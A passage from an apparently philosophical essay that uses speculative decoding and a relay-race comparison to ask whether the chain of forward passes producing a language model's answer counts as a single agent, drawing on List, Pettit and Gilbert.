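Take the sentence about Michael Jordan again, and treat all the less likely tokens as one. Suppose the small model is too fond of "baseball":

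| Token | Small model (d) | Large model (p) | Chance of keeping it | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| baseball | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| any other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The totals exactly match the large model's own probabilities, however bad the small model is. A worse small model only slows generation, because the large model rejects more of its tokens. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* notes that developers also widely use an approximate version, which replaces a rejected token with a fresh draw from the large model's probabilities. In the example, "basketball" would then come up 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.92 = 90.2% of the time instead of 92%, because the small model's preferences would still have a slight effect.

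In the exact version of speculative decoding, replacing the small drafting model changes only how long the text takes to produce, whereas replacing a relay runner normally changes the team's result. By List's rule, we would have no reason to ascribe attitudes to the small model to explain what the text says. Although it may produce most of the tokens, it is more like an assistant whose draft an editor changes until it reads just as the editor would have written it.

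*Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2025) extends the method to a series of models, each checking the one below, and colours each token by the model that generated it. One can therefore know the source of every token and still learn nothing about whose judgement the text expresses. The method also does not show that a chain survives a change of model without loss. The large model computes its own keys and values for every token it keeps, so its internal states continue throughout the answer.

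### Where the comparison breaks

Runners and passes differ in at least five ways.

| | Relay runners | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the leg | Each exists before the race and can remember it afterwards | Each begins and ends with its own computation |
| Differences between members | Each has her own strengths | All have the same weights |
| Refusal | Each can decline to run | None can decline |
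| The goal | Each knows that the team is trying to win | A pass may represent the finished text, but probably not itself as a contributor |
| The course so far | Each needs to know only where to take the baton | Each can draw on everything that earlier passes stored |

Pettit allows for agents that don't last long enough to update their attitudes, so the brevity of a forward pass doesn't rule out agency. But because a pass is brief, nobody can hold it responsible afterwards, whereas a coach can criticise a runner who dropped the baton. This matters for Gilbert's joint commitments but not for whether the chain has beliefs.

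Having the same weights isn't decisive either. Identical quadruplets running a relay would still be four agents, each with her own view of the race and her own reasons for running. But if each sister knew everything the previous one knew and always wanted the same things, we would hardly need four sets of attitudes to explain the race. The passes come close to this, so their shared weights matter mainly because the passes also have no private information.

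Refusal and knowledge of the goal matter for membership because Pettit expects members to go along with what the group requires. A pass can make a refusal likely by giving a high probability to the first words of "I can't help with that". But that refusal applies to the whole answer, and later passes may continue it or take it back. A pass cannot drop out and leave the task to the others, so the refusal is better ascribed to the chain.

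Four couriers could carry a sealed parcel across a city, each covering one district without knowing where the parcel came from or where it will end up. Each courier is an agent, but they aren't a team, because they don't share the goal of getting the parcel across the city. If anyone intends the whole journey, it is whoever planned the route. An ordinary forward pass in the middle of a proof is even less like a team member than a courier is, since it may not be an agent at all.

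We learn the most about the chain from the last difference. A fourth runner doesn't need to know how the second one ran, and the team could reorder its runners and still finish in about the same time. The passes in a proof can't be reordered, because each one builds on the results of earlier ones. Later passes can keep to a plan or correct a mistake only because they can access that earlier work. This supports the view that the chain is an agent, but one whose later stages remember its earlier ones, which is how we describe a single person.

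The relay-team comparison fits the virtual instances in a conversation where a reasoning model takes over from a standard one better than it fits the forward passes within one answer. The two models have different weights, each produces a long stretch of the conversation, and the second can reject the first's plan.
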